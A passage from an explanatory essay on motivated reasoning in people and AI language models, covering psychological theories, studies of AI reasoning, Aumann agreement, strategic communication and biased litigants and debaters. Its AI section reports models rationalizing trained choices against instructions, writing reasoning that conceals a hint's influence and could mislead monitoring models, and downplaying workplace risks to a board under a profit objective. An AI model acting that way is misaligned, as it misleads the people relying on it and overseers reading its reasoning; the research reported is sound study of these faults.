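The main difficulty with this theory is that people also fool themselves when there is nobody to persuade. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of someone playing the computer game *Civilization* at 10 p.m. who decides that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. In another example, a person would do better to apologise in an argument but invents a story in which he did nothing wrong. The theory works better for a man who arrives two hours late to collect his partner and convinces himself that he had a good reason, since believing it may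 help him convince her.

Engelmann's participants also had no audience when they misjudged the striped patches. Supporters of the theory can reply that a habit that evolved for argument may persist when people are alone. But if the habit operates in every situation, the theory no longer predicts when people will be biased.

### A side effect of pursuing goals

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI, argues that motivated reasoning follows from the way people select thoughts. He uses "valence" to mean roughly how appealing or unappealing a thought seems.

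Byrnes notes that wishful thinking has limits, since people do not keep opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash. He thinks this is because the part of the brain that makes predictions learns from its errors, and finding the wallet empty corrects the prediction whatever the owner wants. But a different system controls what a person looks at and thinks about, and it favours thoughts and actions that seem good. A person can therefore bias her beliefs by controlling what evidence she gets. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists, read fifty of them, and avoid thinking about how she chose them. Her predictions will then adjust to what she has read.

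People can avoid arguments against their opinions without planning to. They learn from experience that if they take a good opposing argument seriously, they may start to doubt their opinion. If doubt is unpleasant, the thought of reading the argument becomes unpleasant too, so they put it aside before reading it.

Byrnes thinks the same process makes it hard to look for flaws in one's own plans. A man who wants to open a coconut enjoys imagining it open, which keeps him searching for a way to do it. An engineer who asks how her design might fail has to keep an unpleasant outcome in mind, so she is inclined to stop early. Companies sometimes give the search for flaws to a separate team that wants to find them.

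Anxious people seem to do the opposite, as when a parent imagines one disaster after another because a child is late home. Byrnes accepts that this is an exception and attributes it to involuntary attention. Anxiety, like an itch, forces a person to think about something whether or not the thought is appealing. This is plausible, but his theory then needs a separate account of when fear makes people avoid thinking about a threat and when it makes them dwell on it.

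Byrnes's theory predicts less bias where mistakes hurt quickly and often. Few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A voter can be wrong about politics for decades without suffering for it. Brunnermeier and Parker also predict less bias where mistakes do more harm, but in Byrnes's theory the person has to learn from the consequences, so a large bonus that she will hear about later may make little difference, which fits the experiments on pay. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and their predictions are very accurate, although Brunnermeier and Parker say that repetition does not seem to be the reason.

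The theory seems best suited to explaining why people leave envelopes unopened or refuse a medical test. It is less clear how it would explain errors about Engelmann's patches, which disappeared before participants could choose what to look at. Participants could only have been selective in how they used the impression the patches left.

#### Learning not to look

Scott Alexander offers a similar explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning means repeating what led to reward and avoiding what led to pain. If a lion mauls someone on a trip, he benefits from becoming less inclined to make such trips. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if his visual system learned the same way, it would stop recognising lions and one would eat him. Alexander infers that the brain uses reinforcement learning to train behaviour but mostly not perception.

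Some activities fall between behaviour and perception. People turn their heads towards a yellowish blob to find out whether it is a lion, and open a file to find out whether their taxes are overdue, though they often put off opening the file. Alexander suggests that the brain may handle such tasks partly with systems that learn from reward. If reward controlled these tasks completely, a person could come to believe that his taxes were done no matter what letters he received. If reward had only slight control, he might just learn not to check.

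Alexander calls this speculative. He gives no way to tell which kinds of thinking reward can train, except by seeing which ones turn out biased, so the idea does not yet predict much.

#### Two planners in one head

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes that people have two systems for evaluating plans. An old one favors plans that feel good soon, and one that evolved recently in humans weighs distant consequences and what other people will think. The older system keeps trying out thoughts until one leads to something pleasant. For the person playing *Civilization*, the thought that this turn is a bad place to stop satisfies the newer system long enough to keep the game going.

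On this account, motivated reasoning did people no good even in prehistory. The post argues that it survived because long-range planning was very useful and evolution has not had time to remove the faults, and that it would be much stronger evidence of the trait's usefulness if many other mammals were found to reason similarly.

In a comment on the post, Byrnes objected that nobody knows whether a dog or a mouse engages in motivated reasoning. He also saw no need to explain why evolution had not removed it. Nobody asks why evolution left humans unable to fly, because no small genetic change would give people wings. A mind that selects thoughts by how good they seem may likewise have no easy way to avoid motivated reasoning.

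Another commenter pointed out that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket and competitors overrate their chances of winning, without any obvious short-term reward. The two-planner account could explain this if the belief itself feels good, but it would then depend on belief-based utility and no longer be an alternative to that explanation.

#### Planning as if success were certain

A third commenter suggested that the brain may plan by a method known in AI research as planning as inference, and may apply it carelessly. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the method and what can go wrong with it. Instead of asking which action would bring the most reward, the planner assumes that things will go well and works out what it probably did to bring this about. It gives each possible course of events a weight:

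probability of the events × exp(total reward)

This is the exponential formula again, with *d* equal to 1. It causes no trouble if the result of each action is certain, because the planner favours actions that lead to more reward. But if results depend partly on chance, assuming success also changes which chance outcomes the planner expects.

Suppose the player will get a reward of 1 if he goes to bed now. If he plays on, he has a 20 per cent chance of waking up rested anyway, for a reward of 3, and an 80 per cent chance of waking up tired, for a reward of −2. Playing on is worth −1 on average, so he should go to bed. The table shows what happens if he starts out equally inclined to do either.

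| | Assuming success throughout | Keeping the true odds of being tired |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he plays on | 60% | 12% |
| Expected chance of waking rested if he plays on | 97% | 20% |

In the first column, the small chance of a very good result dominates the calculation. Levine describes such a planner as optimistic and risk-seeking, because it behaves as if it had some control over chance. His solution is to keep the planner's beliefs about the world at their true values, so that assuming success changes only which action it chooses. This must apply to beliefs about both the present situation and what will follow, since assuming success would distort both.

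The commenter suggests that the brain sometimes confuses what it can decide with what it can't, and treats being tired tomorrow as a choice, like staying up. Levine writes about algorithms and does not claim that people plan this way. But the calculation shows that a system can form wishful beliefs even if it gets no pleasure from them and has no one to persuade. So if people's beliefs fit the exponential formula, the fit would not show why they hold them, because a taste for pleasant beliefs and a fault in planning can produce the same numbers.

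### Letting goals break a tie

An agent may sometimes be right to let its goals influence what it believes. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) consider an agent whose evidence supports two sets of beliefs equally well, but which cannot keep both in mind when it plans.

One example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that liberal policies reduce unemployment, that government spending also reduces it, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Someone he trusts then convinces him that liberal policies will not get him re-elected. He must now give up either his belief that liberal policies reduce unemployment or his belief that lower unemployment will get him re-elected, and he has no evidence about which is wrong.

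If the politician stops believing that lower unemployment wins elections, he will do nothing and may miss a chance to win. If he keeps that belief and gives up his belief in liberal policies instead, he can still try government spending. If lower unemployment does not win elections, he would have lost anyway. Boella and colleagues therefore advise him to keep the belief that it does. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, in which he would keep believing in liberal policies because he wants them to work. They also note that the argument is valid only if his choice does not affect which belief is true.

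The distinction is less secure than it looks. When Boella and colleagues formalize the example, the politician should give up the belief they had advised him to keep if he follows a cautious rule that compares the worst results of each choice. The rule that favors keeping the belief compares only the best possible results, and they themselves label it "wishful thinking".

The politician could also avoid the problem by not choosing a belief. Suppose he gives each possibility a probability of one half, values re-election at 10 and puts the cost of the spending at 2. If the spending is sure to reduce unemployment, and lower unemployment is his only way to win, the spending is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to him on average, so he can go ahead while still unsure whether it will work. An agent with too little time or memory to consider both possibilities may have to plan as if one were true, which Lynch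 calls acceptance, but this gives the agent no reason to become more confident that it is true.

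## Do AI systems engage in motivated reasoning?

Levine's planner formed wishful beliefs without getting pleasure from them, so an AI system could in principle do the same. Most experiments on AI have studied language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further, for example by rewarding answers that people like. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can examine both.

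### What "motivated" means for a language model

Researchers usually call a model's reasoning motivated when it supports an answer that came from something other than the reasoning, such as a tendency from training, a hint in the question or a role the user assigned. To show that a desire distorted a belief, they would also have to show that the model has beliefs and desires.

It is easier to show that a language model has beliefs than that it has desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers question a model about the same case in many ways and check whether a single number, representing its belief, can predict all the answers. The probabilities that models state are fairly good measures of such beliefs, especially in the most capable models. Rewarding a model for an answer makes it give that answer more often, but this could reflect a habit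 rather than a desire.

The written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In one set of tests where researchers slipped an answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that this fault is separate from motivated reasoning. A model could accurately describe a biased process, or write a fair argument that played no part in its answer.

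### A trained tendency against an instruction

Howe and Carroll rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, for one tendency and then told it to do the opposite. In one setting, the model chose whether to recommend a smaller benefit now or a larger one later, and the researchers rewarded it for recommending the earlier one. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They went through the questions ten times. In four other settings, they rewarded patience, caution, risk-taking or compliance with harmful requests.

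The researchers then gave the model new questions, along with a list of principles that favoured the opposite choice. The prompt asked it to say which answer it thought was right and then to work through the principles one by one. The more training the model had received, the less often it followed the principles, and the more often it argued that its trained choice satisfied them. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate option and played down the later one by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Models trained to be cautious and models trained to take risks both made excuses for the choices they had been trained to make.

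Howe and Carroll used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the question and the reasoning, and told it to look for signs such as vague statements and jumps in logic. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples from a single setting. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point of each other in 46. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary.

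Asking the model for its answer first may have encouraged it to make excuses. When the researchers simply told it to follow the principles, it obeyed more often, though in most settings it still became less obedient with training. The rater could also see when the reasoning ended in a forbidden choice, so its scores may partly reflect disobedience.

More importantly, the conflict was about what to recommend, and the experiment doesn't show that the model came to expect less from the later benefit. The model may have argued as a lawyer does for a client, without persuading itself. Such arguments can still mislead other models that read them to check for bad behavior.

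Not all models respond to this kind of conflict with an argument. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares three larger models that had to stay faithful to a source document. For one set of sources, 65 per cent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually did not mention the departure. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful about 81 per cent of the time.

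### Following a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They counted an answer as motivated if the model chose the hinted option with the hint but a different option without it. This definition doesn't require anyone to judge the model's reasoning.

Some hints were suggestions from an expert, and others were labels marking an option as correct. The most effective hints made it look as if the model had already given an answer, and the model was then asked to explain it. Models switched answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, much as people show more wishful thinking when evidence is ambiguous.

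The researchers also trained a program, called a probe, to examine a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning and predict whether it would switch. Given one case in which the model later switched and one in which it did not, the probe correctly picked the one with the switch 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a related test with the model Qwen, a probe was used to identify which option the hint had favoured. Its accuracy was 99 per cent as the reasoning began, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The reasoning in these tests never mentioned the hint.

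These results fit the idea that the model settles on an answer early and then defends it. But the probe may have partly detected the model's uncertainty about a question, which would make its answer easier to change. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the activity they measured causes the switch.

Switching answers can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gives option A a 40 per cent chance of being correct, B 30 per cent, and C and D 15 per cent each. An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong option, says B. By Bayes' rule, B now has a 75 per cent chance, so the model should switch to B. Mirtaheri and Belkin would count its answer as motivated. In such a case, the model errs by giving other reasons for its answer and not mentioning the expert.

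*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model became more confident in its first answer when it could see that answer, but overreacted to advice that contradicted it. After opposing advice, the model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal reasoner would, whereas people defending their views often give such advice too little weight. The model gave supporting advice close to the right weight.

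### A goal in the prompt

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) comes closer to showing that a goal can change a factual judgement. The study gave eight models the role of assistant to a fictional manufacturer. Each model reviewed a document containing an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace incidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. In every document, one of the company's experts offered a reassuring explanation. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, but also cautioned it against both raising needless alarms and missing risks.

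Models recommended telling the board 60.5 per cent of the time with the profit objective, compared with 74.4 per cent without it. With the objective, they were also 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk, and they rated the same facts as less severe. They acknowledged the danger in more than 99 per cent of their reasoning traces. In a follow-up with four models, a profit objective on its own raised dismissals by 8.3 percentage points, while a safety objective made almost no difference.

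According to So, the objective changed what the models perceived as well as what they reported. The severity ratings are weak evidence for this, because a model that works for a company may take "severe" to mean severe for the company, and because a rating is itself a report. A better test would be to ask the models for a definite prediction, such as the number of injuries next quarter. The effect also varied between models, from more than 15 points in o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini to nearly zero in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

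### Giving a model a political identity

Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, told eight models to answer as people with particular political or social identities, and gave them two tasks from studies of people. In the first, the models judged whether headlines were true, and their ability to tell true from false fell by up to 9 per cent when they were assigned an identity. In the second, which came from research on numerical skill, they interpreted figures about gun control. Models with a political identity were up to 90 per cent more likely to read the figures correctly when the right answer suited that identity. At that maximum, a model that was right 40 per cent of the time when the answer didn't suit its identity would be right 76 per cent of the time when it did.

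Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They repeated four political experiments with ten models, without giving the models an identity. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law. Those who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation followed their party more closely. Pate and colleagues checked whether the different versions of each experiment moved models in the same order as people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the best result for any model in any study was 0.53, and most were much lower. Many models also refused to give opinions, and only three answered often enough to be analysed in all four studies.

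Both findings can be right. A model with no assigned identity has no party to defend, so asking it to justify its affiliation may have little effect. Dash and colleagues assigned their models an identity. The two teams also measured different things, and a model can favour its assigned side on gun control without reacting as people do to every change in an experiment.

Pate and colleagues did add identities, including a political party, to one of their studies, and the models still did not match people. That study tested how people react when someone casts doubt on the science of fracking and carbon nanotubes, so it was not a close repeat of the gun control task.

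It is also unclear whether the models in Dash's study were biased or were playing a role well. A user who asks a model to answer as a committed partisan may want the partisan's mistakes too, and the model could produce them without sharing the partisan's beliefs.

### The same data under different labels

Most of these studies used small or older models. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) as agents that could write code and choose their own analyses. In one task, the agents received 20,000 invented medical records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang kept the records the same but labelled the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X".

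The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused cancer when Yang called it alcohol, and least likely when he called it vaccination. He found the same pattern with data about election fraud and a possible invasion. In each case the agents leaned towards the conclusion they had considered more likely before seeing the data.

Someone who already has good evidence that alcohol causes cancer should be easier to convince, so the conclusions alone do not show a bias. Yang therefore also looked at how the agents worked. In the medical records, the exposure raised the risk of cancer, but an analyst could hide this by adjusting for doctor's visits after the exposure. Whether that adjustment is a mistake does not depend on whether the exposure is labeled alcohol or a vaccine. Yet the label affected which analyses some agents ran and how they judged the results.

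Yang calls this evidence of motivated reasoning "suggestive", and it was weaker in the other two tasks. An agent that checks a surprising result more carefully may be behaving sensibly, as Kelly argued about people. Yang also uses "motivated" to mean protecting an existing belief, which is closer to confirmation bias than to wishful thinking. The vaccine label mixes the two, because developers may have trained models both to know that vaccines are safe and to avoid spreading false alarms about them.

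### Are models optimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report that 14 of 16 models are optimistic and that only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are pessimistic. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100 per cent. Their score is:

score = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

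They call a positive score optimistic. But the formula adds the two answers and subtracts 100, so swapping the answers for success and failure would leave the score unchanged. The score therefore cannot distinguish optimism from pessimism.

| | Success | Failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimist whose answers are consistent (true chance 50) | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| A pessimist whose answers are consistent (true chance 50) | 30 | 70 | 0 |
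| GPT-5.4-mini, average answers | 57 | 56 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average answers | 43 | 49 | −8 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks among the most optimistic models, although it gave failure almost as high a probability as success. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that its score comes from overstating both. A positive score shows that a model tends to overstate the chance of whatever outcome the question names. This is a real inconsistency but not wishful thinking, and it disappeared when the scenario stated the true odds.

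A medical study found a bias that looks more like pessimism. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then changed the patient's breathing measurements for the better or the worse while keeping the model's previous estimate the same. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, but equally large improvements lowered it by 26. They ran this test on only one model, Qwen3-8B.

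An estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by measuring each change as a share of the room available. Moderate and strong signs of worsening still had more effect than matching improvements, though the pattern was weakly reversed for slight changes.

This correction also skews the comparison. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in either direction. Bad news should raise the risk to 50 per cent, which is 38 per cent of the possible rise. Good news should lower it to 6 per cent, which is 71 per cent of the possible fall. A fair reasoner who starts low would therefore seem to favour good news. Qwen's bias towards bad news was largest among the patients with the lowest starting estimates, so the correction does not explain it. It remains unclear whether the good and bad measurements were equally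 informative, because a doctor might learn more from a fall in oxygen than from an equal rise.

### Training data, tuning or desire?

Tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, affects how models state probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after tuning. Scores fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models, in one case from −34 to +7. The researchers suspect that the Llama developers' emphasis on helpfulness made their models overconfident, but have not tested this.

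Training data could explain other results. Models are trained on a great deal of partisan argument, which would help them play the role of a partisan. They are also trained on medical writing, in which missing a patient's decline may matter more than missing a recovery. This might explain Qwen's response to bad news, though Zeng and Zhang did not test the idea and say they do not attribute human-like mental states to models.

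An older experiment shows how a bias that looks like wishful thinking can come from learning to earn rewards. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues had Claude v1.3 play imaginary slot machines (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). When a result was better than the model expected, it moved its estimate of the machine 87 per cent of the way towards that result, but only 10 per cent when the result was worse. If it expected 25 cents, winning 50 cents would raise its estimate to about 47 cents, while winning nothing would lower it only to about 22.

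The pattern reversed for machines the model had not chosen, and disappeared when the prompt said that someone else was playing. A wish to believe in its own choices would explain these results, but Schubert and colleagues found the same patterns in simple agents they had trained only to earn as much as possible at such games. They suggest that the uneven learning may be a good strategy for this kind of task.

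The results of these studies can all be explained without assuming that the AI systems had desires. A better test could follow the factory game, which gave people a reason to hope for one answer but no reason to give that answer unless they believed it. This would be hard to do with a language model, because telling the model that one outcome would be good for it might only lead it to write what a hopeful person would write.

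### Telling models to be unbiased

Simple warnings have not worked well. Dash and colleagues found that prompts meant to remove the bias caused by assigned identities mostly failed. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 about optimism, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its score of +10.

When Zeng and Zhang raised Qwen's earlier estimate from 10 to 90 per cent while holding the patient's current condition fixed, its new estimate rose by 26 points. They tried to stop the model from relying too much on its earlier estimate by telling it either to consider the current evidence first or to remember that the earlier estimate might be wrong. Each instruction reduced the effect by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the model more accurate, and the second made its errors slightly larger.

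Yang had more success with specific instructions. In two other versions of the medical task, he made it clearer what the agents should estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. This left the agents less room for choice, and the differences between the labels shrank, though some remained.

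## Can agents with different goals come to agree on the facts?

People often have to settle facts with someone who wants something different. In a lawsuit, for example, both sides need to estimate what a judge would award. They can still agree despite their different goals. The walker and the gardener wanted opposite weather, but the same evidence should have led them to the same probability of rain.

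Epistemic alignment here means that agents agree on the facts because they have responded to the same evidence, even if their goals differ. A buyer and a seller can be epistemically aligned about a car's condition while arguing about its price. Two people who share a delusion agree but are not epistemically aligned.

### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know these probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem does not require the two people to want the same thing.

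Suppose the walker and the gardener both start from the forecast's odds of 1 to 3 for rain. Only she hears the patter, which raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. He looks at a barometer instead, and its reading is four times as likely in dry weather as in rain, so his odds fall to 1 to 12, or 8 per cent.

They then tell each other their probabilities. He knows that she started at odds of 1 to 3, so he can infer that her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, even if she doesn't mention the patter. She can work out the strength of his evidence in the same way. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, each of them should multiply 1/3 by 6 and divide by 4, which gives both of them odds of 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

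Two people can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know. Suppose each secretly tosses a coin and looks at the result, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each says 50 per cent, and neither learns anything from the other's estimate, although together they have the answer. They would do better to share their evidence, which here means telling each other how the coins landed.

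Motivated reasoning violates the condition that people update by Bayes' rule. It may also give them different priors, if their wishes influenced their earlier beliefs. Lying violates the common knowledge condition, because a person's true probability cannot become common knowledge while she hides it. People with different goals can therefore fail to agree either because they mislead each other or because they sincerely misjudge the evidence.

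### When the speaker has a reason to mislead

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much an expert can tell someone whose goals differ slightly from hers. Suppose an engineer knows how high a flood barrier a town needs, while the town considers every height from 0 to 1 metre equally likely. The town's loss is the square of the difference between the height it builds and the height it needs. The engineer wants the barrier 0.1 metres higher than necessary, and her loss is the square of the difference between the height built and the height she wants. The town knows this, and she cannot prove what she says.

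If the town believed any figure she gave, she would say 0.6 metres when it needed 0.5. The town would expect this and subtract 0.1, so she would have a reason to say 0.7. The town therefore cannot rely on an exact figure from her.

The town can rely on a vaguer report. Suppose the engineer says only "low" or "high", and the town takes "low" to mean below 0.3 metres and "high" to mean above it. It builds to the middle of the range, which is 0.15 metres after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the town needs exactly 0.3 metres, the engineer wants 0.4, which is equally far from both heights. If it needs less than 0.3, she prefers the result of saying "low", and if it needs more, she prefers the result of saying "high", so she has no reason to lie.

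She cannot credibly use three messages. She will be honest at each boundary only if each range is wider than the one below it by four times her bias, or 0.4 metres. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the three would need about 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 metres, and only 1 metre is available. With a bias of 0.25 metres or more, she could not credibly use even two messages.

The two messages still reduce the town's average loss from about 0.083 to 0.031. But the engineer knows the exact height, and a small difference in goals stops her from passing it on. The model also allows a worse outcome in which the town ignores her and she has no reason to say anything useful.

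Nobody in this example has a biased belief. After hearing "high", the town correctly thinks it needs a barrier between 0.3 and 1 metre high. The problem would disappear if the engineer could show the town her measurements. She would gladly show them when the need was great, so the town would take a refusal as a sign that a low barrier was enough.

### When both sides are sincere

Showing people the evidence is less effective when they sincerely interpret it differently. Suppose a developer wants to build on a plot of land and a neighbour wants to stop her. Both have read the same survey and must judge whether the ground is stable. If their beliefs follow the exponential formula and each has a stake equal to *d*, the developer multiplies the odds of stable ground by *e* (about 2.72), and the neighbour divides them by *e*.

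| Odds of stable ground, given the evidence | No bias | Developer | Neighbour | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 2 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 2 |

The developer and the neighbour remain 2 apart in log odds however much evidence they share. Their probabilities move closer together, and when the evidence puts the odds of stable ground at 99 to 1, both are nearly sure that the ground is stable. But the developer puts the chance of unstable ground at 0.4 per cent and the neighbour at 2.7 per cent, about seven times as high. If a collapse would kill people, that difference could lead them to disagree about whether it is safe to build.

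This is a fairly mild form of bias, because each person's wish counts only once. If people give unwelcome evidence too little weight each time it arrives, sharing more evidence can widen their disagreement. Rex, who gave unfavourable reports half their weight, was 96 per cent sure that his article was sound after six good reports and six bad ones. A rival who instead halved the weight of the favourable reports would have put the chance at 4 per cent after reading the same twelve.

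#### Correcting for the other person's bias

The developer and the neighbour could still agree if they knew how biased they both were. When the survey is evenly balanced, the neighbour says 0.27, which is odds of 1 to *e*. Anyone who knows that he divides the odds by *e* can multiply by *e* to recover even odds. Dividing by *e* likewise corrects the developer's 0.73. A known bias therefore hides no information.

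Usually they do not know the size of the bias. A developer who says 0.73 may have looked at balanced evidence and been biased by a factor of *e*, or she may have had good evidence and no bias. They cannot tell which from one answer. They might be able to tell from a long record of her judgements, if the ground turned out to be stable only half the time when she said 0.73, but few people have such a record on the questions they argue about.

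People also tend to overlook their own bias. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people in a mock lawsuit who were told about this kind of bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The warning did not reduce the bias or make settlements more common.

If the developer believes that she is unbiased, she may attribute the whole disagreement to her neighbour's bias. She will then multiply his odds by *e*² instead of *e*, which raises his probability from 0.27 to 0.73, and conclude that he would agree with her if he were honest with himself. He can make the same mistake about her, in which case neither becomes more accurate, even though each has allowed for the other's bias.

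### People who are given a side

Lawyers may overrate their clients' cases because they prefer to take cases they believe in. Experimenters therefore have to assign people's sides to find out whether those sides distort their beliefs. One well-known series of experiments did this by randomly assigning people to sides in a lawsuit.

#### Litigants

The lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describe an experiment in which two people received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver being sued. Both knew that a judge had read the same material and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each predicted the award, with a bonus for getting within $5,000 of it, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had half an hour to agree. Each side paid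 $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay, up to $25,000. If they failed to agree, they had to accept the judge's award, which was $30,560.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied when people learned which side they were on. When people learned it before reading the case file, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $18,600 higher than those playing the driver did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading the file and making their predictions, the motorcyclists' predictions were no higher than the drivers', and only 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

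This design addresses several other explanations. In earlier experiments, pairs with very different predictions settled less often, but stubbornness might have caused both the one-sided predictions and the refusal to compromise. Here, chance determined who learned their side early. Bluffing does not easily explain the predictions either, because exaggerating made people less likely to win the bonus. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, explains that private information can prevent a settlement even when neither side is biased, but both sides in this experiment had the same case file and knew it.

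The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, people again settled less often when they knew their side before reading the file, but the difference was substantially smaller.

Two sides can settle even if they predict different outcomes. Landeo describes a model by Steven Shavell in which a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to pay, by at least the sum of their legal costs. In the experiment, those costs could total $50,000, so a pair whose predictions were $18,600 apart could find a settlement at the start that both would prefer to the judge's decision. But each failed round used up $10,000 of the possible saving, and after four failures the remaining $10,000 was less than the gap between their predictions. If each side waited for the other to change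 its prediction, they could lose their chance of a deal.

In *Creating Convergence*, which used the same case, predictions differed by an average of about $6,600 within pairs who settled and $41,800 within pairs who did not. Some participants had received help thinking about the case more evenly, which the next section discusses.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reviews related work that suggests how such a gap arises. In an earlier study with the same kind of case, participants on each side remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and expected a judge to find their own arguments stronger. In a mock criminal case by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, offering students €100 for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias.

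Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants would have done better to accept an offer they had refused. These mistakes cost defendants about $1.1 million on average, compared with $43,000 for plaintiffs. But cases tend to reach trial when the two sides disagree about what will happen, so some of these errors would occur even if litigants' estimates were right on average across all disputes.

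#### Debaters

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether experience and open argument correct the bias. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers then asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. One statement, for a debate about free movement in the European Union, was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a survey thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good.

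Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters gave a statement about 7 percentage points more credence when it helped their side. They also predicted whether their side would win most of the debates on the same motion taking place in other rooms, and the two sides' predictions differed by about 6 points.

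The debaters then argued for an hour. Afterwards, the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had grown to about 8. Neither change was large enough to show clearly whether debate reduces or increases the bias. The debaters had paid at least some attention to their opponents, since they now counted more arguments for the other side than before.

This is only a partial test of what happens when people share their evidence on the factual statements. The debaters had not been allowed to research the topic, so the survey figure might never come up in an hour of argument. It is more surprising that they remained so confident in their side's case, since both sides had heard the same speeches.

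The bias was about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Experienced and successful debaters showed less of it in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence. Judges at two of the competitions predicted that debaters would come to believe in their assigned sides, so the debating community seems to know about the bias but hasn't eliminated it.

Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also disagreed about the facts, and some evidence suggests that this gap narrowed during the debates. This may be because the debaters' assigned sides often had nothing to do with their politics. A debate may bring people closer only on questions where they have nothing to defend.

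#### Forensic experts

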